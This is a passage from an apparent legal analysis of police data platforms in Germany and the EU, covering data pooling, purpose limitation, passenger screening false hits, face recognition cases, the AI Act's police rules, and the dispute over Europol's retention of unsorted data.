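The rules on purpose discussed so far take effect when an officer searches, but Botta objects to what happens before that. The Berlin bill allowed police to merge, link and prepare personal data on the platform permanently. Its conditions on dangers and crimes applied only to the later analysis, so records could be added without meeting any separate condition. Botta considers this storage serious enough to need the same justification as covert surveillance, including an identifiable danger. Because the bill required no such justification, he concludes that it was unconstitutional however strict its rules on searching were.

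Germany's federal data protection commissioner had reached the same conclusion about an earlier federal bill. *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (Specht-Riemenschneider, 2024) said the Federal Criminal Police Office's pooled data would have included anyone who reported a burglary. If police never solved the case, that person would have stayed in the database until the burglary could no longer be prosecuted, at least ten years later. The pool would also have held medical reports, the names of rape victims and details of what had happened to them.

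In its explanation of that bill, the government gave a technical reason for pooling, arguing that police can analyse data quickly only if at least the basic stock is already merged, up to date and in a single format. That is a fair reason to prepare some data in advance, especially for cases where a life is in danger, but it does not show that the stock has to include every burglary victim.

The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment describes how Hesse's platform already copied data from three databases automatically and synchronised them at regular intervals. The judges therefore knew of a standing pool, which casts doubt on the argument by both Botta and Specht-Riemenschneider that the court was thinking only of data that police assemble for each analysis. The judges did not object to the pool as such, but they did not approve it either, since they examined only the threshold for analysis.

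Botta's argument also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form allows pooling only when there is an identifiable danger. That rules out a permanent pool, because police cannot know in advance whose data a future danger will make relevant. The weak form requires the law to set conditions for adding a person's data to the pool and a date for removing it. Botta criticises the current laws and bills for having neither. A legislature could meet both requirements and keep the platform, for example by pooling data on suspects and their close contacts and leaving victims' records in the original system. The weak form is easier to defend, and overseers can already use it to ask of any bill what must be true of a person before her record enters the pool.

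### Choosing the datasets, and what the choice costs

According to Bergemann and Kinz, a legislature can best control how intrusive an analysis is by choosing which datasets it may use. The Federal Constitutional Court listed many ways to do this. A law can confine the platform to data that police in the same Land collected themselves, or to data from one kind of police work, such as counter-terrorism. It can cover only people whom facts connect to sufficiently serious crimes. It can also exclude biometric data or certain file formats, or limit how long telephone traffic data is kept. Germany's Counter-Terrorism Database Act already contains several such limits.

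Limits on datasets also help overseers, because an inspector can compare the list in the statute with the databases actually connected without having to understand how the software draws its conclusions. If the accident reports are not on the platform, a search there cannot include them, even if the supplier changes, a new feature is added or an officer is careless.

Police and interior ministries reply that nobody can find a link in data left out, which is how Hesse defended its first law. The argument is correct, and every exclusion will eventually make the police miss a lead. But hospital files and tax returns could also contain a link, so that possibility cannot settle which data belong on the platform. A legislature has to estimate how often a dataset would help in serious cases and compare that with the number of uninvolved people it would bring in.

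As an intermediate option, police can leave a dataset in its original system and query it when a case gives them a reason. Hesse did this with data from other Länder, and the Berlin bill did it with state registers. An officer who already has a name or a number can still find links to it, but police lose the chance to discover connections that nobody had thought to look for. Searches for such connections are the hardest to justify under purpose limitation.

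### Changes of purpose under EU law

The Law Enforcement Directive applies alongside the German constitution. In Case C-180/21, decided in December 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered how the directive treats the use of data for a new purpose. Bulgarian prosecutors had recorded a man as a victim in a criminal investigation and later charged him over the same incident. The court held that investigating a crime and prosecuting someone for it are separate purposes, even within one case. The prosecutors' later use of his data was therefore for a new purpose, and his status as a victim when they collected it did not affect this.

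Article 4(2) of the directive still requires such a change to be authorised by law, necessary and proportionate. The prosecutors also wanted to use information from other files to defend themselves against the man's claim for damages. The court ruled that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation governs that use, because defending a civil claim is not a law enforcement task.

The judgment makes it harder to treat "fighting crime" as a single purpose covering every police use, but its practical effect depends on national law. The directive does not make reuse depend on whether police could collect the data again, so if a legislature authorises many new purposes in general terms, the only remaining limits are necessity and proportionality. A person's status as a victim also does not prevent her data from being used against her later.

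Training AI on police records is also a change of purpose. Botta objected to a clause in the Berlin bill that let police use personal data to train and test AI systems, and leave the data identifiable if anonymising them would take disproportionate effort. The clause also allowed transfers to third parties without sufficient safeguards. GFF (2026) raised a similar objection to federal drafts that would let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police train systems on large amounts of police data, some of it highly sensitive. The German test fits this use badly because police have no power to question a burglary victim to improve software, and training does not follow a lead in any particular case.

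### Data from outside the police

Neither Hesse's nor Hamburg's law excluded data from private bodies. Hesse's police said they added data from social networks only in individual cases and with a court order, but the statute did not impose these limits. The Berlin bill prohibited connecting the platform directly to the internet but let officers add separately stored datasets from social media and online forums.

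Face images show why the source of data matters. Clearview AI, a US company, copied billions of photographs from websites and sells searches of them. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor after staff had used the service without authorisation. It found that the police had processed biometric data unlawfully and had not assessed the risks beforehand. Later that year Finland's deputy data protection ombudsman reprimanded the National Police Board because a unit investigating child sexual abuse had tried the service. The police had to ask Clearview to erase the images they had sent. In both countries officers had begun using the service before their organisation had decided whether this was lawful, so a legal limit on the platform would not have stopped them.

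The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or camera footage. Specht-Riemenschneider pointed out that this leaves police with no realistic way to match a face against the whole internet. They may not build the database themselves, and by general agreement they should not become customers of Clearview or its competitor PimEyes. Their remaining option would be to collect all the photographs on the internet afresh for each search, which she considered technically unrealistic.

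She also showed that such a search could reach people who were only possible witnesses. If someone filmed a crime at a folk festival, for example, police could have matched the faces of many visitors against images on the internet to identify them.

Legislators are still pursuing the idea. Germany's migration office can already match asylum seekers' biometric data against the internet, and according to GFF the federal drafts would remove safeguards from that power and let the office use private providers. The legality of such outsourcing could depend on a narrow question of wording, since the AI Act's ban is aimed at creating or expanding a scraped database, and a customer may argue that it only searches one. In *KI für alle*, a critical survey of the new police laws, Jennissen (2026) warns that the laws would turn the internet into a police database.

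The re-collection test cannot be applied directly to data that police buy, because there is no earlier police measure with which to compare the new use. For example, a police force might buy a year of location data that phone apps collected and brokers sell for advertising. An overseer can still ask what power police would have needed to obtain the same information themselves. Following one person's movements for months would require long-term observation or access to telephone records, both of which the Federal Constitutional Court treats as serious intrusions. Buying the information from a broker should not lower the threshold police must meet.

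### Access rights, missing labels and lost origins

Hesse's government told the court several times that the platform gave users access to different data depending on their role. The court accepted that such a scheme can help to enforce purpose limitation. But no law or regulation laid it down, so the police could have changed it at any time. Having access to data also does not make every search of it lawful. An officer may have permission to open the burglary files but no lawful reason to search them for a drug network. Access controls come closer to a legal limit when a statute requires them to take into account the purpose of the search as well as the officer's rank or unit.

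Police can apply these rules only if each record carries a label identifying the measure that produced it. The laws of Hesse and Hamburg required such labels, with exemptions that police used widely. Everyone who addressed the matter at the hearing agreed that police were not labelling data in practice, and that in the case management system they could not. Hesse's ministry said that intercepted communications were used only in analyses meant to avert a danger. The court doubted that police could keep to this limit, because case management data reached the platform without a stage at which anyone could filter them.

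The later laws have the same problem. Botta expected the labelling duty in the Berlin bill to have little effect because its exceptions were so broad. In its complaint against Bavaria's law, GFF (2025) argues that the law hardly limits the kind and amount of data, and objects to including data from serious intrusions.

Poor labelling can harm people long before a court reviews the system. According to FIfF, a German association of computer professionals, 32 journalists lost their accreditation at the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg. One was a photographer whose official criminal record was clean, but police files contained 18 entries on him, including one for causing an explosion. Such an entry is dangerous to rely on unless it also records where the allegation came from and what became of it.

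When data are copied, the record of where they came from is more likely to be lost. For example, if investigators use a radio cell query to obtain a list of phones under the Code of Criminal Procedure, the code restricts the list's later use for averting dangers. The court could not tell whether an equivalent restriction applied to a list obtained under Hesse's police act. Two lists that look identical can therefore fall under different rules, and once a platform has converted both to the same format without labels, nobody can tell which rules apply to which list.

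Hesse's regular synchronisation solved part of the problem, because a record deleted from the source also disappeared from the platform. But synchronisation would not remove a chart that an officer had already saved or sent to another force. Germany's police are now planning a shared "data house" under a national programme called P20. According to Arzt (2025), its official aims include improving data quality and storing each fact only once. A single shared record could keep its label more reliably than a dozen copies, but if that label were missing or false, the error would reach every force that uses the record.

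## Restricting the methods of analysis

A platform that holds only permitted records can still analyse them in ways that nobody can check. Courts and legislatures therefore also limit what the software may do with the data. The most detailed European ruling on these limits is *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), in which the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with the screening of air passengers.

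### Fixed criteria for air passengers

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the booking data of everyone flying into or out of the EU to a police unit in the country concerned, and lets states include flights within the EU. The data cover names, itineraries, contact details, payment and baggage. Before the passengers arrive or leave, the unit's software looks them up in databases and tests their bookings against criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals who are not in any database. A criterion for drug couriers might be a ticket bought in cash the day before a long flight, with a return two days later and no baggage.

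A Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's version of the system. The court called it "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance, but upheld the directive by reading its vague passages narrowly. For instance, the "relevant databases" now include only those listing people and objects that the authorities are looking for or have placed under alert. The crimes covered must be serious and have at least an indirect link with air travel.

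The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which the court read literally as ruling out machine learning that can change the criteria, their weights or the assessment process without human intervention or review. If nobody can tell why a program matched a passenger, the officer reviewing the match cannot check the reasons for it, and the passenger cannot show a judge that it was discriminatory.

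The court's reasons for the ban apply more widely than the ban itself. Suppose a developer trains a model on old cases, freezes it and has senior officers approve it before use. Because the model no longer changes, a government could call its criteria pre-determined, even though the senior officers may understand them no better than the reviewing officer does. The wording of the ban may permit such a model, but under the court's reasoning it should be prohibited unless someone can explain its individual matches.

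Criteria that people write themselves must meet conditions too. They must single out travellers whom police could reasonably suspect. They may not rely on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinion or health, and a neutrally worded criterion is also unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Police may look instead at how people prepare and make their journeys. The criteria must also take exonerating circumstances into account, such as, in the courier example, an employer who sends the passenger on the same trip every month. The unit must review its criteria regularly and use what it learns to reduce false hits.

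### How many hits are wrong

Human reviewers found that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false hits. The court took this figure from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which accompanied a review of the directive.

The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2021), used the same document to estimate how many people this affects. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59 percent of passengers, and the units passed 0.11 percent on to other authorities. At those rates, the software would flag about 5.5 million of 924 million passengers a year, and officers would clear about 4.4 million of them by hand and pass on about 1 million. The estimate is rough because it applies 2019 rates to 2018 passenger numbers and includes some flights that the system may not have covered. Far fewer people face any consequence. *Passenger data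 at German police* (2021) reports that 5,347 people identified by Germany's passenger unit became targets of police measures in 2020.

Poor data explain part of the error. Airlines collect bookings to sell seats, and a booking often contains no date of birth, so a traveller with a common name can match a wanted person's entry and there is no way to tell the two apart. But even excellent data would leave many false hits, because real targets are as rare as the 100 smugglers among a million travellers.

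Suppose police screen 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are real targets. Their tool finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It produces 900 correct hits. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,000 people, which makes 9,999 false hits. Only 900 of the 10,899 hits are right, or about 8 percent. The general formula is:

share of hits that are right = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + non-targets × false-hit rate)

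Changing one assumption at a time shows what helps:

| Change to the example | Correct hits | False hits | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| The tool finds every target | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9% |
| The tool wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| There are only 100 targets | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Police search only 10,000 people connected to a case, 100 of them targets | 90 | 10 | 90% |

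The result depends mainly on the false-hit rate and the choice of whom to search. The number of targets a tool finds, which suppliers like to advertise, hardly affects it. The last row also supports legal thresholds on statistical grounds. If officers need specific facts before they search, they search groups in which targets are less rare, and the same software becomes much more reliable. However, the narrow search finds 90 targets and misses any outside the group.

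An overseer cannot do this calculation without the false-hit rate, and often nobody has measured it. The Fraunhofer Institute SIT examined Bavaria's version of the Palantir platform in 2023 at a cost of €430,000. Kurz and colleagues write in their submission for the Chaos Computer Club that the institute could not estimate how often the software raises false alarms.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the EU court never said how many false hits would make a system disproportionate. The court found that false hits made passenger screening less useful but not useless, since the screening had identified some dangerous travellers. The EDPB was less convinced by the Commission's evidence. The Commission had offered 13 case studies without detailing their circumstances, and in at least one of them an ordinary border check would have caught the fugitive anyway.

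A fixed limit would be hard to justify in any case, because the harm depends on what follows a hit. A tool whose hits are right 8 percent of the time may be acceptable if a hit only leads an officer to spend two minutes comparing dates of birth, but a hit from the same tool would be indefensible as grounds for searching someone's home.

### What the human reviewer has to do

In the example, reviewers must reject about eleven of every twelve hits. If they recognise 95 percent of the false hits and keep all the correct ones, 500 innocent people remain alongside the 900 targets. If they recognise only half of the false hits, about 5,000 innocent people remain, making up 85 percent of the names that go forward.

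The CJEU made the suitability of the passenger system depend on this review. Member states must give reviewers clear rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in a relevant crime. The unit may pass on a hit only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion, and it must document each review so that others can check whether the review was lawful. Authorities that receive a hit may not take a decision with serious consequences for a person based on the automated result alone. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's finding prevails.

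An officer reviewing a hit can correct the software's mistakes only with information the software lacked, such as a passport scan or an answer from the police force that issued the alert. The EDPB warned that checks are often inconclusive because the date of birth is missing.

Even a well-designed review can turn into approval by habit. Kurz and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to question a program's results less than a colleague's. Workload makes this worse. At 15 minutes each, the 10,899 hits in the example would take more than 2,700 hours to review. If an officer clears a man who later plants a bomb, she will have to explain herself to an inquiry, but she may never hear again about an innocent traveller she passed on. Approval is therefore the safer choice for her, particularly when the software gives a score without reasons and she has nothing specific to disagree with.

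An overseer can check whether reviewers are really assessing hits by comparing their rejection rate with the expected share of false hits. If only 8 percent of hits can be right and reviewers confirm 60 percent, they are not really reviewing them. The overseer can also add known false hits to the queue to see whether reviewers reject them. Europe's passenger units rejected more than four in five hits in 2019, so they were clearly not just approving every hit, although many of those rejections may have been easy cases of two people with the same name.

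### A secret model and an open-ended power

Dutch authorities used a system called SyRI to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud, and not even a judge could examine its method. SyRI linked records from many public bodies, on matters such as work, housing, benefits and debts, and a risk model then flagged people for investigators. The government kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt, and did not tell people that the system had flagged them.

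The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but they could not verify how the model worked and so could not tell whether its intrusion into private life was justified. The authorities had used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods. Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* reports that the court saw a substantial risk of discrimination by social and economic status and ethnicity. Several cities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using the system in 2019, and the government did not appeal, according to the Dutch privacy organisation Privacy First.

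The government's worry about fraudsters was reasonable, since a published list of risk indicators tells people what to avoid. Under the passenger judgment, a state can address this by keeping a model from the public, but not from the court. Police need not show a passenger the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must explain enough about how the criteria work for her to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program. She must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

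South Wales Police's system, AFR Locate, was much easier to understand. It took faces from a live camera feed, compared them with a watchlist and deleted the image if there was no match (New Law Journal, 2020). It could match 50 faces a second against a list of fewer than 800 people. An officer checked each match before anyone approached the person. Ed Bridges went to court after the police scanned his face while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest against the arms trade.

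He won in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, calls it the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The police lost on three points:

- No clear rules governed where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on the watchlist, so the interference was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires.
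- Their data protection impact assessment was deficient.
- They had breached their duty to consider equality, because they had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or members of ethnic minorities.

The police pointed to the officer who checked each match, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for testing the software, since people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The judges did not find the two deployments disproportionate. The judgment therefore leaves face recognition available to a force that writes proper rules and tests its software for bias.

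UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* puts the case for the police well. It argues that nobody would object if officers with perfect memories stood at public gatherings and looked out for 800 wanted people, so it is not obvious why a cheaper computer should be worse. The low cost is part of the reason, because a force has very few such officers and must choose where to send them, while a system that can match 180,000 faces an hour could run on every shopping street. Written rules have to replace the limit that staff shortages used to set.

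### Self-learning systems and personality profiles in Germany

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cited the passenger ruling when it discussed self-learning systems in its 2023 judgment. The judges feared that a system which keeps rewriting officers' search profiles could move so far from its original programming that the state could no longer supervise it. They added that if the software comes from a private company or a foreign state, outsiders might manipulate it or read the data unnoticed.

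Police may still use self-learning systems if special procedural safeguards make up for the reduced scrutiny. But if a statute lets police run an analysis before there is an identifiable danger, it must expressly exclude such systems.

The personality profiles that concerned the court can also contain guesses, because software can fill gaps in what police know about someone with assumptions based on their contacts or on mere correlations. For example, police may hold a woman's address and a noise complaint she once made. The software might infer from the people she phones that she probably belongs to an extremist group. No officer ever observed this, and she cannot dispute the inference because she does not know it exists.

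A legislature can prevent much of this by restricting the kinds of results the software may produce. A map of streets where burglaries are likely interferes less with anyone's rights than a list of likely burglars. The legislature can also cap the number of matching steps the software takes before a person must decide whether to continue.

The judges held that even software with rigidly programmed steps can be so complex that neither the officers nor the people affected can follow it, and that the law must provide protection in that case too. For complex matching, they suggested that statutes may have to require the state to monitor the software's performance over time. This usefully corrects the passenger ruling, because a thousand interacting rules written by people may be harder to audit than a small model that learned its weights from data.

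In December 2024 Hesse lifted restrictions on the use of AI in police data analysis, officially explaining that AI should extend what hessenDATA can do. According to Kurz and colleagues, the law now permits systems that learn from police data and create new links themselves. It allows more complex analysis for more serious reasons, but does not specify which methods count as complex. The law conflicts with the 2023 judgment if it lets police use self-learning systems before there is an identifiable danger.

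### What the AI Act adds for police

Besides the ban on scraping faces from the internet, the EU's AI Act contains several prohibitions that matter to police and have applied since February 2025:

- Police may not use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of her or from her personality traits. AI may still support an officer's assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.
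- They may not use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, although they may label or filter biometric data that they hold lawfully.
- They may not run live face recognition in public spaces, except to search for missing people and certain victims, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

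The word "solely" narrows the ban on prediction. If a police force adds one relevant fact about a person's conduct to the profile, it can argue that the ban no longer applies. Kurz and colleagues suggest that the prohibitions also cover searches without grounds, but the Act does not list such searches. The German constitution deals with them more directly.

The Act classes many of the police uses it does not prohibit as high-risk, including software that profiles people in criminal investigations or assesses how reliable evidence is. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools already regularly fall into this class. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, document how the system works, build in automatic logging and state how accurate it is. The police force must assess the system's effect on fundamental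 rights before first using it and assign competent people to supervise it. The Act also requires providers to design the system so that these supervisors stay aware of automation bias.

These duties suit a product with one supplier and a stable purpose. In Hesse, Palantir's staff maintain the modified version of its software that the police use. Kurz and colleagues complain that nobody has settled who would be responsible for faults after an update, and want the statute to name the provider.

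None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The EU has postponed them for police systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Until then, overseers have to rely on constitutional law, the Convention and the Law Enforcement Directive. The directive already gives supervisors a reason to ask for most of the documents that the high-risk duties will require.

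Even after that date, the public will learn little. Most high-risk systems go into a public EU database, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. A supervisor can use the register to find out which tools police have, but a journalist cannot, nor can someone who must show a constitutional court that a secret analysis probably affects her.

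The Act also excludes AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body uses it. If a police force and an intelligence service buy the same program, the police must comply with the Act, but the service need not as long as it uses the program only for national security. If the service also uses it for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. Counter-terrorism work often serves both national security and law enforcement, and the agency itself usually makes the first decision about which purpose applies.

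### Whether police may use language models

Hesse's law requires the analysis to produce reliable findings of fact, with methods that are largely free of errors and discrimination. Kurz and colleagues argue that today's language models cannot meet this standard. They cite the models' error rates, weak reproducibility (the same question about the same data can give different answers) and weak traceability (it is hard to reconstruct how an answer came about).

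The objection about error rates is the least likely of these to last. Error rates differ greatly between tasks and models, and police can measure them on files whose contents they already know. Detectives who read 100,000 messages also overlook things, so the model's errors should be compared with theirs.

Reproducibility is largely a matter of engineering. A force can keep one version of a model, turn off the randomness in how it chooses words, and record every request and answer, so that an inspector can repeat a request under the same conditions. But Hesse's law lets the head of the authority, or someone she appoints, order "essential changes" to the system, and Kurz and colleagues warn that updates can make earlier results impossible to retrace. They want police at least to document which version ran in which configuration at any given time, a demand that anyone who defends language models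 on grounds of reproducibility has to accept.

Traceability is the harder problem, and the best reply is that it does not always require explaining the model. Suppose a detective asks a model to find messages about a weapons delivery on a seized phone. It returns forty messages and their positions in the chat. She reads them in the original and relies on that text, so a joke the model mistranslated does no harm if she or an interpreter notices the error. How the model found the messages matters about as little as how a tip led police to a document.

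This reply fails if she asks the model which of the phone's 300 contacts is most likely to take part in an attack. The model can rank them and give fluent reasons, but no message in the phone establishes the ranking, and the reasons may not be what produced it. She could only check the model's opinion against her own. A legal boundary between finding a record and judging a person is therefore better than one between language models and other software.

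Even when a model only searches for records, a detective who reads the results cannot see what it missed, which may include the message that clears her suspect. Police can reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the messages the model left out and by giving the defence access to the whole phone.

German law does not currently distinguish between finding information and judging it. In its 2023 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court used "self-learning systems" and "artificial intelligence" as equivalents. That makes it hard to argue that a language model falls outside the exclusion of self-learning systems just because it has stopped learning, so a statute that allows analysis before there is an identifiable danger should probably exclude language models even from simple searches. Once there is such a danger to a particularly weighty interest, *Artificial intelligence in court*,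 a commentary from the German research institute bidt, describes the position as "yes, but", meaning that AI is allowed with special safeguards. The court did not specify those safeguards, but it could do so when it decides the pending complaint against Hesse's law.

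## Limiting how long unsorted data may be kept

Limits on purpose and method assume that an agency knows whose data it holds, but Europol did not know this for much of its data. National police sent it copies of whole devices, which it stored without a deadline for analysts to work out whose data they contained. In January 2022 the EDPS imposed a retention limit, a date by which an agency must erase data unless a stated condition is met. Europol had to sort new data within six months or erase them.

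### Why nobody knew what the datasets contained

Europol has helped national police examine computer data since 2002. In 2008 it set up a separate forensic environment, which it used for material too large or too awkwardly formatted for its ordinary analysis network. The EDPS (2020) found that analysts had also come to use this environment for general crime analysis, because police were collecting far more digital material. Detectives who might once have sent Europol a list of suspects' numbers were now sending everything on the suspects' phones. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, member states also sent a Europol task force large volumes of phone records, police reports and travel information, according to CORRECTIV's *They protect the law while breaking it* (2026).

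The states had their own analysis tools, but they turned to Europol because their cases crossed borders and they wanted to find links with cases elsewhere. Often Europol could learn whom a dataset concerned only as its analysts extracted names, numbers and addresses from it.

Some datasets came from a known suspect, so everyone in them had some link to that person. Others were what the EDPS called "extensive lists of indiscriminate data", mostly about people with no connection to any crime. Europol compared data from a series of apparently connected attacks to find people who might have been involved. Such a comparison works only if the lists are complete, so the sender cannot easily remove innocent people first.

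### What sorting involves

Data subject categorisation means sorting the people in a dataset into the categories Europol may process. For operational analysis, the EDPS's *Decision on the retention by Europol of datasets lacking Data Subject Categorisation* lists them as follows:

- suspects and people convicted of a crime within Europol's remit
- "potential future criminals", whom facts or reasonable grounds suggest will commit such a crime
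- contacts, who have sporadic contact with people in those two groups, and associates, who have regular contact with them
- victims, including people whom facts suggest could become victims
- witnesses who might have to testify
- informants who can provide information about the crime

Suppose police in Lyon seize the phone of a man suspected of importing cocaine and send Europol a copy. Someone who texts him every week about deliveries is an associate or a suspect. His dentist is in the phone too, but she is a "contact" in the legal sense only if Europol has sufficient reason to believe that it can gain relevant information about him through her, and an appointment is not enough. She fits no category, and neither do the other parents in his daughter's school chat group. An analyst has to look at their messages to find this out, so sorting the data intrudes on the privacy of the people whose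 data it is meant to remove.

The European Commission reported in 2025 that analysing one phone can take up to three days, even with partly automated tools. Police may seize hundreds of phones in a single investigation. At three days each, 300 phones would take 900 days to analyse one after another, or 180 days if staff processed five at a time. The time needed therefore depends on both the amount of data and how many people and machines the agency assigns to sorting it.

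Europol's limits are stricter than those for national police because Europol compares the data with information from other countries and shares the results with other forces. A mistaken link to a crime can therefore harm a person across the EU, damaging her family life, freedom to travel and job.

### From a reprimand to an erasure order

On 1 April 2019 Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, told the EDPS about major compliance problems in the agency's forensic environment, and on 30 April the EDPS opened an inquiry. On 17 September 2020 the EDPS admonished Europol, concluding that the agency was very likely processing data about people whose data it was not allowed to hold.

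The EDPS (2020) told the parliamentarians who scrutinise Europol that this admonishment, a formal reprimand, was the first it had ever issued. At the time, the EDPS had no power to order Europol to bring its processing into line with the law. It could have ordered erasure or banned the processing, but considered both disproportionate at that stage. It thought Europol was better placed to find a solution that would protect people without severely disrupting Europol's work.

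Europol answered on 17 November 2020 with a plan in five parts:

- Senders would flag large datasets that they had not categorised.
- Europol would label these datasets before anyone extracted data from them.
- Only the staff doing the extraction would have access.
- Analysts would review every three months whether to keep the unsorted data.
- A coordinator would monitor the reviews.

Europol confirmed that, as it introduced these controls, it would no longer use unsorted data in its analyses, search them against new information or share them. But the plan set no end date for keeping the data. When the EDPS asked for one, Europol replied in March 2021 that it would keep the data "for as long as is necessary and proportionate" to support the investigation. In April the EDPS told it to set a maximum period immediately. Europol refused in June, arguing that a default period would not suit its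 core business and would hamper live investigations.

In July the EDPS announced that it intended to set a limit itself, provisionally six months. In October Europol asked it to wait until the legislature had finished amending the Europol Regulation. Meanwhile, Europol offered to keep unsorted data for no more than twelve months, or eighteen in justified cases. This limit would not apply to data from a specific ongoing investigation that Europol was supporting.

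The EDPS rejected the offer. It signed its decision on 21 December 2021 and notified Europol on 3 January 2022. The order required Europol to:

- sort each new dataset within six months of receiving it, or erase it
- sort or erase the existing stock within twelve months, by 3 January 2023
- do nothing else with unsorted data in the meantime
- tell any outside recipients of unsorted data about the erasure
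- report to the EDPS every three months for a year, giving the sender and dates for each dataset and figures on the old stock

### The argument over the deadline

The EDPS accepted that Europol needed some time to sort the data. The regulation did not provide for holding data on uncategorised people, even to categorise them, but Europol could not sort a large dataset without holding it first. If sorting is the only justification for holding the data, Europol may keep them only for as long as sorting takes, regardless of how long the criminal investigation lasts.

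Europol's other safeguards could not replace a deadline. When it announced the order, the EDPS (2022) acknowledged that Europol had dealt with several of the risks. Labels and access controls restrict what staff can do with a bystander's data, but they don't remove the data. Reviews help only if the reviewer can judge whether the agency needs the data, and Europol had not explained what criteria its reviewers applied. Without a deadline, analysts could also leave an extraction officially unfinished for years and search the unsorted data again whenever a new lead came up.

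A limit on how long Europol may keep unsorted data protects the dentist in the example without anyone having to identify her first. She cannot ask Europol to erase a record she does not know about, and Europol cannot recognise her as a bystander until it has sorted the data.

The case for a six-month deadline is weaker than the case for having a deadline. The EDPS borrowed the figure from a provision that gave Europol six months to decide whether incoming data were relevant to its tasks at all. In a Q&A published with the order, the EDPS (2022) said it had carefully assessed how much time Europol needed, but the order contains no measurements of how long sorting takes.

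Europol's main objection was that data can prove relevant long after it is collected. Criminal networks commonly operate for more than ten years, and new information can show that a person who seemed unimportant belongs in one of the categories. For example, a number that seems irrelevant in the first year of an investigation may turn out in the fifth to belong to the network's accountant. After the order, Europol added that its own work and the investigations it supports often take longer than six months (Riehle, 2022, *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*). Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, called the potential risk "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022).

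The objection describes a real loss, but it would also justify keeping the dentist's messages for as long as anyone might investigate the network. Hesse's interior ministry faced the same problem when it argued that any record might one day help to prevent a serious crime. The order also did not apply to the copy held by the police who seized the phone. If they still have it, they can search it again once the accountant's name comes up. Europol loses the chance to notice the number when it appears in another country's case, and finding such links is the main reason states send it data.

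### One dataset under four rules

Suppose Europol received the copy of the Lyon phone on 1 March 2022 and has still not sorted it. The table shows when Europol must erase the copy under each rule.

| Rule | Normal deadline | Latest deadline | If the data belong to a live investigation that Europol supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS order | 1 September 2022 | 1 September 2022 | 1 September 2022 |
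| Europol's offer | 1 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 | No fixed date; Europol may keep the data while it supports the investigation |
| 2022 amendment | 1 September 2023 | 1 March 2025, if the EDPS authorises the extension in advance | No fixed date, if the sender confirmed its own authority to use the data and requested support by 29 September 2022 |
| No limit | None | None | None; in a ten-year investigation, Europol could still hold the data in 2032 |

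The legislature's amendment took effect on 28 June 2022, less than a week before the order's earliest six-month deadline for new data would have fallen, on 4 July. The table uses the amendment's transitional rules for data that Europol already held.

In Article 18(6a), the European Parliament and Council gave Europol 18 months to sort data received after the amendment, or up to three years in justified cases. That maximum is twice the one Europol had offered in 2021. The sorting period also starts later, when Europol establishes that the data fall within its objectives. Europol has up to six months from receipt to decide whether data are relevant to its tasks, so it could hold unsorted data for two years under the normal limit and three and a half years at most. It must inform the EDPS of an extension but no longer needs its permission.

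Article 18a sets no fixed time limit on keeping data for ongoing investigations. It lets Europol process data on people outside the permitted categories if a member state, the European Public Prosecutor's Office or Eurojust (the EU agency for judicial cooperation in criminal matters) asks for support with a specific ongoing investigation. Europol must first conclude that it cannot provide the support without those data. It must keep them separate from other data and use them only for that investigation. It must also record its reasons, but it sends them to the EDPS only when its support ends, which may be years after it began using the data.

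The EDPS wants Europol to treat Article 18a as a narrow exception. Its head, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that on a broad reading, Europol could process data on people with no identified link to crime for well over three years and add them to its systems if a link appeared after ten years (Wiewiórowski, 2023, in *12th Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group*). He feared that the exception would displace the rule that Europol must sort its data.

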